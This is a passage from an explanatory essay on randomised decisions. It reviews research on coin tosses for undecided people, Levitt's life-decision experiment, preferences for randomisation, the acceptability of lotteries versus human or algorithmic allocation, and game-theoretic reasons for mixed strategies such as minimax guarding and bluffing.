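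People may also use the correction to protect their prejudices, since anyone who dislikes the result of a calculation can say that it conflicts with their prior beliefs. The stock manager could guard against this by comparing the software's predictions for earlier products with what those products earned. If its highest estimates were usually thousands of dollars too high, she has good grounds for lowering the next one and a figure for how much to lower it.

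## What does tossing a coin do for someone who cannot decide?

Some people toss a coin when they still can't choose after weighing their intuition against a calculation. Jaffé, Douneva and Greifeneder (2020), in *Solve the dilemma by spinning a penny?*, surveyed 461 members of a German online panel and found that 46% had done this at least once. Of those, 82% had felt something when they saw the result, such as happiness or disappointment, and 65% had suddenly known what they wanted. The last time they tossed a coin, 55% followed the result, 24% did the opposite and 21% made no decision.

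### Stronger feelings

In *Catalyzing decisions* (2019), Jaffé, Reutner and Greifeneder tested whether a coin toss strengthens people's feelings about their options. They asked 78 people to plan an imaginary five-course meal by choosing between two dishes for each course. A coin spun on the screen before each choice. For half of the participants, heads suggested the dish on the left and tails the dish on the right. The researchers asked the other half to ignore the coin.

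Participants then rated how strong a feeling they'd had, right after the tosses, about which dish they preferred. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who used the coin averaged 3.9 and people who ignored it averaged 2.1. The effect size was *r* = 0.42 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), which is fairly large for a psychology experiment. The choices of people who used the coin matched the tosses no more often than chance would predict, so they weren't simply following the coin.

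People who had agreed to ignore the coin may have been reluctant to admit that it made them feel anything. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which all 87 participants paid attention to a die. A one suggested the left dish, a two suggested the right dish, and any other number suggested nothing. Feelings of preference averaged 2.7 after a suggestion and 2.0 after a roll without one, a smaller difference than in the first experiment.

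Participants reported satisfaction after 23% of the suggestions and 7% of the other rolls. Dissatisfaction rose only from 7% to 10%, which could easily be chance. This fits poorly with the popular idea that someone like the stock manager can learn what she wants from her disappointment at how the coin lands. Most people felt indifferent even after a suggestion, perhaps because little depended on an imaginary dinner.

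Reactions seem to be more common when the decision is real. In a later experiment, Jaffé and colleagues asked Swiss students to describe a difficult decision they were facing, and then showed 106 of them a coin toss. Of these, 39% mainly felt satisfied, 16% relieved and 23% disappointed, while the other 23% felt indifferent. More than half had said they didn't want a coin's help. But people may have been more likely to report a feeling because three of the four possible answers were feelings.

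A strong feeling about a coin toss is useful only if it reflects what the person wants. *This outcome feels right!* reports that people's reactions to a toss matched preferences they had stated earlier, so the feelings at least partly reflect what people want. But people who can state a preference in advance need a coin less than people who can't.

In *Deciding advantageously after flipping a coin*, Jaffé and Greifeneder (2022) tested whether tossing a coin leads to better choices. Their 542 participants played a version of the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players learn from experience which choices pay best. Under some conditions but not others, people who tossed a coin were more likely to choose the better option after 40 rounds. They also felt more certain and found the task easier. These results are encouraging, but people facing a personal dilemma rarely get to practice the decision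 40 times.

### Why might a toss reveal a preference?

Cognition and Culture's *Why do we flip coins?*, a 2018 essay by neuroscientist Bahador Bahrami and philosopher Ophelia Deroy, begins with a student who couldn't choose between medicine and engineering. He tossed a coin, got engineering, and caught himself thinking he should make it best of three. He realised he wanted to study medicine and didn't toss again.

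Bahrami and Deroy suggest several ways the coin could have helped. First, a coin has only two sides, so the person tossing it has to reduce the problem to two options and say in advance what each side means. This can clarify a muddled decision even before the toss.

The toss also creates suspense. When people wait for an important event, their heart rate drops and their brain activity changes in a characteristic way, which may prepare them to react more strongly to the result. The essay compares this with buying trousers. A shopper can think about a pair for 20 minutes without any strong feeling, then regret the purchase as soon as the payment goes through. A coin toss could produce a similar reaction without costing anything.

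Finally, the result may help people imagine one future at a time. An undecided student who switches between medicine and engineering never pictures either life in full. Once the coin lands on engineering, he can imagine both being an engineer and giving up medicine. Owning something often makes people value it more, and Bahrami and Deroy think people may also become attached to options still open to them.

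The die experiment gives some support to this last explanation. Participants had two options and waited for a result in every round, so neither the number of options nor the suspense alone can explain why their feelings were stronger when the result suggested a dish. But the die appeared directly above the suggested dish, which Jaffé and colleagues acknowledge may have drawn attention to it.

### Does the trick wear off?

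The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber replied in the comments on Cognition and Culture that he had discovered the trick as a teenager, but that it stopped working after a few uses because each time he overruled the coin, he found it harder to take the next toss seriously. He thinks the trick requires a real but not absolute commitment to obeying the coin. Someone who will certainly obey it learns what they want too late to act on it, while someone who knows they will ignore any unwelcome result has no reason to feel disappointed.

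The experiments suggest that people can react to the coin even when their commitment to following it is quite weak. The Swiss students knew that the decision was still theirs, and most of them reacted anyway. But they saw the coin in a single sitting, whereas Sperber was describing months of use, so the results don't contradict his claim that the effect fades.

Sperber later proposed an app that might make the trick last longer. Users would set the odds of the toss, and the app would point out which option they seemed to favour. They could then toss again with different odds. To give them a reason to care about the result, they would face a small penalty if their final decision went against it.

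### Wanting less information

A coin toss can also make people feel more ready to decide. *Toss and Turn or Toss and Stop?* (Douneva, Jaffé and Greifeneder, 2019) reports five experiments with about 1,000 people. Participants made a preliminary choice, some then saw a coin toss they were free to ignore, and everyone was offered more information before making a final choice.

In the first experiment, 163 people considered whether to renew a store manager's contract. Of those who saw no coin, 91% asked for more information, compared with 73% of those who saw one. The differences were smaller in two follow-up experiments (79% against 75%, and 88% against 79%), and neither was statistically significant alone. If the coin had no effect, combined results this strong would occur about 2% of the time.

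The other two experiments measured how much more information people felt they needed. In one, 257 people guessed which of two backpacks cost more. In the other, 272 people chose which of two little-known medical charities would receive a real donation of 10 pence. In both experiments, people who saw a coin reported less need for information. The coin lowered the reported need by about 0.4 standard deviations in the charity experiment.

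The coin clearly affected how much information people said they wanted, but perhaps only slightly affected how much they used. Those who had seen a coin read fewer items or spent less time on the charities' websites (80 seconds on average, compared with 96), but none of these differences was statistically significant.

Wanting less information helps someone who has been comparing the same two job offers for months, but it could harm someone who hasn't yet looked at the evidence, such as a stock manager who has never checked her software's old forecasts.

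In the backpack experiment, people also seem to have mistaken a coin's agreement for confirmation, though a coin contains no information about the price of a backpack. Of those who saw no coin, 23% changed their first guess, compared with 24% of those whose coin disagreed with it and only 7% of those whose coin agreed. This finding is tentative because Douneva and colleagues hadn't planned the comparison and the coin made no such difference in the charity experiment.

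### A field experiment with life decisions

The American economist Steven Levitt used coin tosses to study much bigger decisions. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) describes a website he launched in January 2013 for people struggling with a choice. Visitors picked a question, such as whether to quit their job, end a relationship or dye their hair, and tossed a virtual coin. Levitt calls the result heads whenever it meant making a change. The site encouraged people who got heads to make the change within two months, and asked those who got tails to leave things as they were for at least that long.

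The site recorded 22,511 usable tosses in about a year, including 2,186 about quitting a job. Levitt surveyed the users two and six months later. About 30% had named a friend or relative, whom he also surveyed. He separated major decisions from minor ones using importance ratings from people outside the experiment.

After two months, 63% of users had acted in line with the coin, compared with the 50% or so expected if it had made no difference. Roughly half of those who got heads had made the change, compared with a quarter of those who got tails. The coin had less influence on major decisions, where 56% acted in line with it, than on minor ones, where more than 67% did. After two months, it had made no detectable difference to whether people moved house.

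### Separating cause from correlation

People who made a change were happier afterwards than people who didn't. This doesn't show that the change made them happier, because the two groups already differed. For example, those who made changes were younger and less likely to be married.

The coin gets around this problem. Chance alone determined who got heads, so the heads and tails groups should have been alike in age, marriage and everything else before the toss. If the toss affected happiness only by leading more people to make a change, the effect of a change is

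(average happiness after heads − average happiness after tails) / (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

For major decisions at six months, heads raised the share of people who made a change by 11.2 percentage points. Levitt's estimates imply that, on a scale from 1 to 10 (Levitt 2016, the working-paper version of *Heads or Tails*), people who got heads were about 0.24 points happier on average than those who got tails. Most people in both groups would have done the same thing whichever way the coin landed, so the method attributes the whole difference to the 11.2% whose decision depended on the coin. That gives 0.241 / 0.112, or about 2.15 points each.

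| | Happiness gap between people who changed and people who didn't | Estimated effect of changing (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Major decisions, two months | 0.78 | 0.55 (−0.4 to 1.5) |
| Major decisions, six months | 1.01 | 2.15 (0.9 to 3.4) |
| Minor decisions, two months | 0.21 | −0.07 (−0.3 to 0.2) |
| Minor decisions, six months | 0.19 | −0.08 (−0.5 to 0.3) |

Only the six-month effect for major decisions is clearly different from zero. It is very large, about the same as a rise in self-rated happiness from 6 to 8, but the true effect could be less than half that size. The two ranges for major decisions overlap, so it isn't certain that the benefit grew between two months and six.

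The estimates for single questions are even less precise. Quitting a job raised happiness by an estimated 5.2 points after six months, with a range of about 0.7 to 9.7, and ending a relationship raised it by an estimated 2.7. The estimated effect of going back to school was almost exactly zero. The working paper also reports that major changes benefited people who earned over $50,000 a year more than those who earned less. The difference could be due to chance, though it would make sense if savings make it easier to leave a job or a partner.

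### How well does the result hold up?

Levitt recruited most users through the audience of his *Freakonomics* books and podcasts. They were mostly young, male and highly educated, and willing to consult a coin about their lives. He accepts that they probably obeyed the coin more than other people would. He also considers whether they were unusually slow to make changes they obviously needed, but thinks such people would already have been much happier after two months. I find this only partly convincing, because someone who leaves a job may need more than two months to find a better one.

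Many users didn't answer the surveys. The site recorded 8,026 tosses about major decisions, but the six-month analysis includes only 2,874, partly because the study ended before some users were due for their second survey. According to the friends, people who had acted in line with the coin were more likely to respond. Levitt calculates that this difference may account for about a fifth of the coin's apparent influence on major decisions at two months and 25% to 30% at six months.

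The happiness result would be less reliable if happy people responded more often after heads and unhappy people after tails. Levitt checked for this pattern using the friends' reports. He found no sign of it for major decisions but did find it for minor ones at six months. The six-month check for major decisions included only about 100 to 150 people in each group, so it could have missed a modest bias.

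Users might also have exaggerated their happiness to justify a painful choice. But their friends reported about the same gap in happiness between people who had made a major change and people who hadn't. This supports the correlation but doesn't confirm the estimated effect of changing. When Levitt tried to repeat that estimate with the friends' ratings, the results were too imprecise to be informative.

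The most serious doubt is about the assumption that the toss affected happiness only through the decision. Jaffé and colleagues found in experiments that a toss can change feelings directly, at least for a moment. Someone who got heads and stayed in a bad job might feel like a coward, and someone who got tails might resent having let a coin keep them there. Small direct effects can greatly distort the estimate because the method divides them by 0.112. If getting heads made everyone 0.1 points happier, whatever they then did, it would add about 0.9 points to the estimated effect of a major change.

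Levitt's checks don't directly test this assumption, but two of his results make it less likely that getting heads raised people's happiness in general. Such an effect should have been strongest soon after the toss, yet he found no clear effect on happiness at two months. It should also have appeared for minor decisions, and it didn't. It is still possible that disobeying the coin affected people's feelings only when the decision was important.

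### Should undecided people make the change?

Levitt found that people who made a major change because of the coin toss ended up happier than those who stayed put because of it. If they had been torn because the options were equally good, the change should not have made them happier. He concluded that people may be too cautious about such decisions. Psychologists call this status quo bias, a tendency to prefer things as they are. Users also made changes less often in the first two months than they had predicted, but they had caught up by six months.

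The result applies to people so undecided that a coin could sway them, so it gives a contented employee no reason to resign. It gives someone who has been torn about leaving a job for months a modest reason to leave, but the estimates for individual questions are too rough to support the same advice about having a child or starting a business.

Levitt's experiment is not a reason to let a coin decide. A fair coin picks the status quo half the time, and Levitt estimated that this was usually the worse choice for users facing major decisions. They would have done better on average if they had all chosen change. The experiment also cannot show whether tossing a coin is better than continuing to think, because it had no comparison group of undecided people who didn't toss one.

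## Would people rather leave a choice to chance, a person or an algorithm?

Visitors to Levitt's website went there to toss a coin, so their behaviour doesn't show how willing most people are to let chance decide. Economists have tested this more directly by giving people choices with real money at stake and observing whether they vary their answers or ask for a coin toss.

### Giving two answers to the same question

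People often answer differently when researchers ask them the same question twice. They may have changed their minds or made a mistake. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) reviews evidence that some people instead vary their answers on purpose because they want to randomise.

In a 2017 experiment on choices between lotteries, Agranov and Ortoleva told participants that they would see each question several times in a row. Nobody had to remember an earlier answer, yet 71% gave different answers to the same question. They did so almost only when neither lottery was clearly better. They thought for a long time about the first repetition and hardly at all about the later ones, as if they were carrying out a plan. When the researchers offered a coin toss for a fee, 29% of participants paid.

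Nadja Dwenger, Dorothea Kübler and Georg Weizsäcker (2018) had people make the same choice twice, then randomly picked which answer would count. 28% gave two different answers, which in effect left the decision to a coin toss. When the researchers offered a free coin toss, 53% took it. They also studied a German university admissions clearinghouse that asks applicants for several rankings of universities and randomly picks one to use. About 14% of applicants submitted inconsistent rankings, even where this gave them no strategic advantage. Some may have misunderstood the form, but the result suggests that people also randomise when more is at stake than small sums in a laboratory.

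Agranov and Ortoleva, in *Ranges of Randomization*, measured how far apart in value two options could be while people still wanted to randomise between them. Students compared a 50% chance of $20 with a sure amount that rose from one row to the next. In each row, they could take either option or set the probability of getting each one, in steps of 10%. Of the 148 students analysed, about three-quarters randomised over a range of values in at least two of three such questions, and 21% never did. On average, they wanted to randomise when the sure amount was between $5.30 and $11.90.

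Surprisingly, 73% of the students were still mixing when the sure amount was above $10. The gamble is worth $10 on average, so a cautious person should take a sure $11. Giving the two options even odds lowers the expected payoff to $10.50 and adds risk.

Part of the explanation may be that a scale of probabilities encourages answers in the middle. Agranov and Ortoleva describe an experiment by Yudistira Permana (2020) in which people could choose "I am not sure what to choose" and get one of the two options at random. This has the same effect as a coin toss, but people used it less than 10% of the time.

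### Could it be noise?

Economists often assume that people compare options with some random error. In these models, a person chooses *x* over *y* if

*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*) + ε > 0

where *u* is how much she values each option and ε is the error. When she values *x* only slightly more, even a small error can reverse her choice.

Suppose someone picks the better of two nearly equal options 55% of the time. If she faces the choice three times, the probability that her answers won't all match is 1 − 0.55³ − 0.45³, or about 74%. If one option is so much better that she picks it 95% of the time, the probability is about 14%. Noise alone can therefore make people inconsistent on hard questions and consistent on easy ones.

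Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* that noise explains most inconsistency. The 2017 experiment had seemed to rule this out, because differences in value explained little once the analysis separated hard questions from easy ones. But its options were either very close in value or far apart, so the labels "hard" and "easy" already captured nearly all of the effect of those differences. Their new experiment had 37 pairs of lotteries, 30 of them with intermediate differences in value. People chose less consistently the more similarly they valued the two lotteries.

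The same experiment included a task in which people could randomise openly. How often they did so didn't match how often they varied their answers to repeated questions. The two should have matched if people had varied their answers in order to randomise.

People chose the coin more often when the options were close. In another experiment, the researchers halved all the prizes in some pairs, which narrowed the gap between the lotteries, and participants tossed the coin more. When the coin cost money in a third experiment, participants chose it only 4.5% of the time, and 165 of the 221 never did. The other 56, about 25% of the group, paid at least once, which is close to the 29% who paid in 2017. The two papers' results seem further apart than they are partly because the 4.5% counts choices and the 29% counts people.

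Alós-Ferrer and colleagues don't deny that some people want to randomise when they can. Their explanation, noise, works best when repeated questions are spread through an experiment. It is a less natural explanation when someone switches her answer seconds later, knowing the question is the same.

### What do people gain by mixing?

Under expected utility theory, nobody has a reason to prefer a coin toss, since the toss can't be worth more than the better of the two options. One explanation for wanting it anyway is that people's preferences are incomplete, meaning they can't rank the options, so they use the coin to decide. Another is that they like the mixture itself, perhaps because it gives them some chance of the large prize and some chance of the safe one. They might also want to avoid responsibility, since they may feel less regret about a bad result if a coin made the choice.

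Dwenger and colleagues asked their participants why they had randomised. According to Agranov and Ortoleva, most said they had been unsure what they wanted, and only a small group gave answers that pointed to regret or avoiding the decision. Early results on losses also count against the responsibility explanation. The same people who liked randomising over gains disliked it over losses, even though people would most want to avoid blame for a loss.

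Some mixing may come from a habit called probability matching. Suppose a bet on red wins $25 with probability 75% and $5 otherwise, while a bet on black has the opposite odds. Red is worth $20 on average and black $10, so always betting on red earns the most on average. Many people instead bet on red about 75% of the time, as if to match the odds, which lowers their average to $17.50.

In *Stable Randomization*, Agranov, Healy and Nielsen tested whether the same people mix in different situations. In their main experiment, 84 people made each choice 20 times on a single screen and were paid for one choice picked at random. Some questions had a clearly better bet, like red in the example. Others offered a choice between a risky bet and a safe payment, and the rest were games against other people.

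In each of the four kinds of task, roughly 70% of participants mixed at least once. If mixing in one task were unrelated to mixing in another, about 24% (0.7⁴) would have mixed in all four and fewer than 1% in none. In fact, 52% mixed in all four and 17% in none, so willingness to mix seems to be a fairly stable trait.

The researchers also tested several mistakes that might explain the mixing. Participants might have thought that a run of reds made black more likely, so in one version a single draw settled all 20 bets. They mixed just as much in that version, and also when the instructions strongly hinted that the researchers didn't want them to.

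The only change that reduced mixing was having participants make the 20 choices one at a time and telling them after each whether it was the one that counted. When one bet was clearly better, the share who mixed fell by more than 20 percentage points, to about 40%, and stayed there when the same people returned to the original format. Mixing didn't fall in choices between a risky bet and a safe payment. Some people apparently learned that betting on black was a mistake, but saw nothing to correct when neither option was clearly better.

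Agranov and colleagues conclude that most existing theories can't explain their results. The others simply assume that people like mixing, which doesn't explain why they do.

### Refusing to toss for a life

People are much less willing to use a coin when someone's life depends on the decision. Keren and Teigen (2010), in *Decisions by coin toss*, asked Dutch students about two injured drivers and one free intensive care unit. A 69-year-old woman had the right of way, and the 32-year-old man who caused the crash had more years left to live. Of the 61 students who compared the arguments for treating each patient, 59% thought they were equally strong. Another 58 students decided what to do, and only 17% chose to toss a coin.

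When the researchers asked other students which course of action was fairest, the share who chose the coin rose to 36%. In a similar dilemma about a kidney transplant, 53% judged the arguments equal and 26% chose the coin.

Choosing a patient directly isn't illogical if the arguments for each are equally strong, because neither choice is worse. But of the 48 students who did so in the first experiment, 31 chose the young man. If those 48 had been the doctors on duty, the woman would have had about a one in three chance of getting the bed, compared with one in two under a coin toss.

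Keren and Teigen suggest that people expect a decision-maker to have reasons and to answer for the result, and a coin can do neither. Courts have taken a similar view. A New York judge was officially censured for tossing a coin to choose between sentences of 20 and 30 days. His critics objected to how he had chosen, but didn't claim that the sentence was wrong, as both options were apparently acceptable.

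People object partly to the coin itself. In later experiments, they found using a coin more repugnant than the general principle of using a random device, although they could accept a coin to guard against a biased decision-maker.

In *Lottery or Triage?*, Thomas, Roope and colleagues (2025) found the same reluctance in a much larger study. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they asked 15,380 people in 14 countries about a clinic with 1,000 nurses and 500 doses of vaccine. Half of the respondents read that the clinic would draw names from a container. The others read that independent physicians would study the nurses' medical histories and choose those who would benefit most. Respondents rated their agreement that the method was appropriate on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 37 for the lottery and 61 for the physicians' choice.

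The committee scored higher than the lottery in every country, but support for the lottery ranged from 21 in Chile to 62 in India. Indian respondents rated the lottery higher than Chileans rated the committee (51). These comparisons are risky because people in different countries may use such scales differently.

The students in the crash experiment were told that the arguments were balanced, whereas the vaccine committee could use information that the lottery ignored. Some people may therefore have preferred the committee because they wanted to help the nurses at greatest risk, rather than because they disliked chance.

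### Making chance look like something else

*The acceptability of lotteries in allocation problems* (Bouacida and Foucart, 2020) reports an experiment in which 197 participants each entered five moves of rock-paper-scissors. They then chose whether to try to win a reward by playing those moves against a past player drawn at random or by a coin toss. The game was almost as unpredictable as the toss, because their chance of winning it was between 44.8% and 55% whatever moves they entered. About two-thirds chose the game.

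Overconfidence doesn't explain this choice. The researchers told some participants their exact odds, and 58% of those with less than an even chance still chose the game. With a reward of $1.40, however, even the worst set of moves lowered their expected winnings by only about 7 cents.

The researchers then replaced the coin with a guessing game. Each of 89 new participants guessed heads or tails five times and won if at least three guesses matched a computer's random calls. Their chance of winning was one half whatever they guessed, as with the coin. This time only 42% chose rock-paper-scissors. Being able to guess seems to have made a lottery with the same odds more acceptable.

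In the published version, *Rituals of Reason*, Bouacida and Foucart (2025) describe this as a liking for control and an aversion to lotteries, particularly when the alternative resembles a test of merit. Governments may respond to the same feelings. France once used lotteries to break ties for university places, but after criticism it switched to a system with many more criteria, whose weights the universities don't publish.

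In a land programme in Nepal, participants could have their plots assigned entirely at random, or draw a place in a queue and choose from what was left. In *Why give up the ability to choose?*, Holland and Bhusal (2020) found that almost half preferred random plots, although in theory everyone should prefer the queue. They found no evidence that people had misunderstood the methods, feared risk, felt social pressure or wanted to be generous.

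People who accept a coin toss can still feel it was unfair because of who flipped the coin. Furrer, Wilson and Gilbert (2025), in *An illusion of unfairness in random coin flips*, ran 11 studies in which 5,925 people competed to get something good or avoid something bad. Losers thought the toss was less fair, and liked their opponent less, if the opponent had called and flipped the coin. Winners thought it was less fair, and felt guiltier, if they had flipped it themselves.

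Part of the reason was that people believed the flipper could influence the result. The flipper also seemed to have an advantage just from acting before anyone knew the outcome. These reactions were quick and hard to correct, so explaining that the coin is fair may not satisfy the loser.

### Comparing an algorithm with a lottery and a person

Johnson and Zhang (2025), in *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, surveyed 4,378 American parents about a school district that had too few tutors for its struggling students. The district was considering an algorithm that would predict which students were likely to repeat ninth grade. Each parent compared the algorithm with one of four other methods and said which was fairer.

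| Alternative to the algorithm | Parents who thought the algorithm was fairer |
|---|---|
| Weighted lottery | 81% |
| Simple rule | 61% |
| School counsellor's judgement | 56% |
| Requests from parents | 54% |

All five methods considered students' grades and family finances, so even the lottery gave needier students better odds. Parents still disliked it because a tutor might go to someone who didn't need one. Large majorities at every level of education and across the political spectrum disliked the lottery.

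Parents disagreed much more about human judgement. Among those with a college degree, 70% thought the algorithm was fairer than requests from parents, compared with 40% of those with no education beyond high school. Among liberals, 62% thought so, compared with 32% of conservatives.

Support for the algorithm fell when the researchers then told parents that it had wrongly rated students who moved between districts as low need, because it lacked their old records. Most parents who had called the algorithm fairer now opposed using it. Opposition was strongest among those with less money or education, whose children such an error would be most likely to harm.

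The parents were judging an imaginary district, but the participants in *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2022) were deciding about money they had earned themselves. They worked in pairs and earned tokens through luck, effort and talent, then chose either an uninvolved person or an algorithm to redistribute them. They picked the algorithm in about 63% of cases.

The researchers expected people to choose the algorithm mainly to avoid human bias. To test this, they sometimes revealed which of two paintings each player and the human decider preferred, a trivial detail that can make people favour those who share their taste. About 64% chose the algorithm either way. A stronger source of bias, such as race or friendship, might have had a larger effect.

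Participants rated the algorithm's decisions as no less fair than the human ones, but were slightly less satisfied with them. The algorithm's method may explain why. Chugunova and Luhan had asked 506 people what division was fair, and the algorithm used their answers as probabilities. For example, if one player had earned 100 tokens through effort and the other none, it had about a 76% chance of leaving the tokens alone and about a 22% chance of splitting them equally.

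The algorithm was therefore a kind of lottery. It could split the tokens someone had earned through effort and leave another player's lucky winnings untouched, which is hard to justify under any common principle of fairness. Participants reacted most strongly against decisions that followed no consistent principle. They had heard only that the algorithm would determine a fair distribution from survey data, so they may have wanted an algorithm partly because they didn't expect it to decide at random.

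In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) asked 5,639 participants to choose between a $5 donation for a mosquito net that would protect one child and a $7 donation for vitamin supplements for seven children, or to hand over the decision. In a first study, 17% of those who could hand it to an AI system did so, compared with 7% of those who could hand it to another participant. In larger samples from Germany and the United States, those figures were 28% and 18%. Most people in every group kept the decision.

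Of the people who explained why they had handed the decision to the AI, 44% said it would decide better and 19% mentioned responsibility. Of those who explained why they had handed it to a person, 4% expected a better decision and 44% mentioned responsibility.

But people may have persuaded themselves that the AI was competent. The researchers had told them nothing about how it worked. Participants who could use it rated its moral ability higher when the donation was real (2.81 out of 5) than when it was hypothetical (2.63). Those who could only hand the decision to a person rated the AI's moral ability 2.47 in both cases. Hüholt and Szech think people adjusted their beliefs to justify passing on a burden, although the difference is small.

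Offering a coin flip would have helped test that interpretation. If people mainly wanted to escape the decision without burdening another person, they should have found a coin about as attractive as the AI, but if they wanted a better decision, they should have preferred the AI.

### Why do the results conflict?

Bouacida and Foucart note that people often use chance to make their own choices but dislike being the subject of a lottery. This explains much of the difference between the laboratory coin tosses and the vaccine survey, but there are exceptions. In an experiment that Agranov and Ortoleva describe, about a third of participants tossed a coin to decide between keeping €7.50 for themselves and getting €5 each for themselves and another person. When both options, money or a mug, were for themselves, only 6% did. In a field experiment by Xing Zhang and Songfa Zhong (2020), potential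 donors gave 20% more when they could toss a coin to choose between charities.

A donor who tosses a coin between two charities doesn't have to tell a patient that she lost a hospital bed by chance. Tossing a coin between a selfish option and a generous one might let someone feel partly generous. The mug experiment is harder to reconcile with the 53% who took the free coin toss in Dwenger and colleagues' study, but people who clearly preferred the money or the mug had no reason to toss a coin.

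Studies of algorithms conflict too. Hüholt and Szech cite Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2018), who found that people disliked machines making moral decisions in medicine, law and driving, even when the results were good. People in such studies usually judge a hypothetical decision that someone else has to make. They may want a human to struggle with a hard choice, but feel differently when they have to make the choice themselves.

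The person's role can't be the whole explanation, because Chugunova and Luhan's participants were subject to the decision and still preferred the algorithm. They had been told that the algorithm drew on the views of several hundred people, while the human was an anonymous stranger. *Do People Like Algorithms?* reports surveys in which a brief account of an algorithm's data persuaded many respondents to favour it, although at least a third had a firm preference for either a human or an algorithm. The algorithm also had a much smaller lead over the school counsellor, who had professional training, than over the stranger.

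None of these studies gave the same people a choice between chance, a person and an algorithm for the same decision. The best evidence for a ranking comes from combining two surveys. In the tutoring survey, the algorithm was slightly more popular than the counsellor and much more popular than the lottery. In the vaccine survey, the experts were more popular than the lottery. In both, the alternatives to the lottery were meant to find the people who needed help most. If nobody could tell who those people were, the lottery would lose its main disadvantage, but Keren and Teigen's students mostly rejected a coin toss even then.

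## When is a random choice better than any fixed one?

In the experiments on coin tosses, some people paid for a toss. Expected utility theory implies that they wasted their money.

The proof is short. Suppose a person takes option A with probability *p* and option B otherwise, and that A is at least as good as B. The expected utility of this mixture is

*p*U(A) + (1 − *p*)U(B) ≤ *p*U(A) + (1 − *p*)U(A) = U(A)

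The mixture is worth as much as A only if she is certain to take A or the two options are equally good. Otherwise it is worth less, because the coin sometimes gives her the worse option. The same is true with more options, since an average can't exceed the largest number in it.

Even when two options are equally good, the theory permits a coin toss but doesn't recommend one. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, points out that a biased coin is then as good as a fair one, although people who toss a coin often want a fair one.

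The proof assumes that each option has one definite value, which stays the same whether the person chooses it directly or by tossing a coin. It also assumes that she can compare the options without spending time, effort or money, and that she can carry out whatever plan she makes. The arguments for random choice apply when one of these assumptions fails.

### Guarding two gates

A guard can watch only one of two gates. An attacker gains 2 by finding gate A unguarded, 1 by finding gate B unguarded, and nothing by meeting the guard. The guard loses whatever the attacker gains.

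If the guard always watches A, an attacker who knows this will go to B and gain 1. If she always watches B, he will go to A and gain 2. So with any fixed plan, she loses at least 1 to an attacker who can work it out.

Now suppose she watches A with probability *p*. An attack on A gains 2(1 − *p*) on average, and an attack on B gains *p*. The attacker will choose the target with the larger gain, so she does best by making the two equal. Solving 2(1 − *p*) = *p* gives *p* = 2/3, and either attack then gains 2/3 on average. She could roll a die before each shift and watch A if it lands on one to four.

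| Guard's plan | Average gain from attacking A | Average gain from attacking B | Loss if the attacker knows the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always watch A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always watch B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Toss a fair coin | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Watch A with probability 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The fair coin does no better than always watching A. Randomising helps only if the guard gets the odds roughly right.

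The attacker can't count on gaining anything if he always attacks the same gate, because the guard may be there every time. But if he attacks A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3, he gains 2/3 on average wherever she stands. Since she can also hold his average gain to 2/3, neither can do better against a capable opponent.

The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that such a number always exists when two players each have a finite number of options and one player's gain is the other's loss. This is the minimax theorem. If L is the guard's average loss, *p* her probabilities and *q* the attacker's, then

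min over *p* of [max over *q* of L(*p*, *q*)] = max over *q* of [min over *p* of L(*p*, *q*)]

The left side is the smallest loss the guard can guarantee, and the right side is the largest gain the attacker can guarantee. Without randomising, the two can differ, and here they would be 1 and 0.

The theorem is consistent with the earlier proof, which assumed that the value of watching gate A doesn't depend on how the guard decides to watch it. That assumption fails when the attacker anticipates her plan. If she knew that he would attack each gate half the time whatever she did, she should always watch A, which would lose 0.5 on average, compared with 0.67 for the two-thirds mixture. Mixing limits how much she can lose to an attacker who anticipates her plan, but she gives up the chance to exploit his habits.

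Whether choosing at random is worthwhile depends on which player is better at guessing what the other will do. Zollman describes a match between the professional poker player Annie Duke and Erik Seidel, who knew her play well and adapted faster than she did whenever she changed it. She stopped trying to outguess him, adopted a strategy that limited her largest loss, and beat him.

The attacker's uncertainty protects the guard, who doesn't have to be uncertain herself. Richard Bellman and David Blackwell showed in 1949 that poker players can use their own cards in place of a coin. In Zollman's simplified version, two players put in $1 each. One has a card showing 0.5, which both can see. The other draws a hidden card with a random number between 0 and 1, and may bet another $2. The first player then either gives up or matches the bet, in which case the higher card wins.

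The player with the hidden card should bet whenever it is above 0.5, and should bluff with half of the cards below it. A third of her bets will then be bluffs, and her opponent will lose $1 on average whether he matches a bet or gives up. She could toss a coin for each losing card, but bluffing with every card below 0.25 would work equally well. Her opponent gains nothing from knowing this rule, because he can't see the card.

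### Imitating randomness

A guard with no die might try to make up a random sequence in her head, but people tend to do this badly. *Why Be Random?* (Icard, 2019) reviews experiments in which participants who tried to produce random sequences included too few long runs of the same answer. Twenty tosses of a fair coin have about a 77% chance of containing a run of four or more. Someone who avoids such runs is easy to exploit, because after three of the same in a row an opponent can bet on a change.

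People are better at choosing randomly when they have something to lose. Amnon Rapoport and David Budescu (1992) had participants play a competitive game for money, without asking them to be random. The participants' choices passed fairly strict statistical tests of randomness. A few players used simple patterns and did as well as a random strategy or better, presumably because they had noticed patterns in their opponents' play. Others who tried this did worse.

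In 2002, Pierre-André Chiappori, Timothy Groseclose and Steven Levitt, who later ran the coin-toss website, found that penalty takers and goalkeepers in football also appear to vary their choice of side randomly. They have to do this in a fraction of a second, without a coin.

### When the advice is a mixture

Some computed advice is itself random. A poker solver, a program that calculates a strategy close to the minimax one, may recommend betting with a certain hand 70% of the time and checking the other 30%. In 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using software that randomises where they set up checkpoints and when dogs patrol the terminals.

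Advice like this is easy to override for bad reasons. Suppose that software uses the two-thirds mixture to tell the guard which gate to watch. If she goes to A on half of the nights it sends her to B, because A is more valuable, she will be at A on five nights in six. An attacker who notices can go to B and gain 5/6 on average instead of 2/3.

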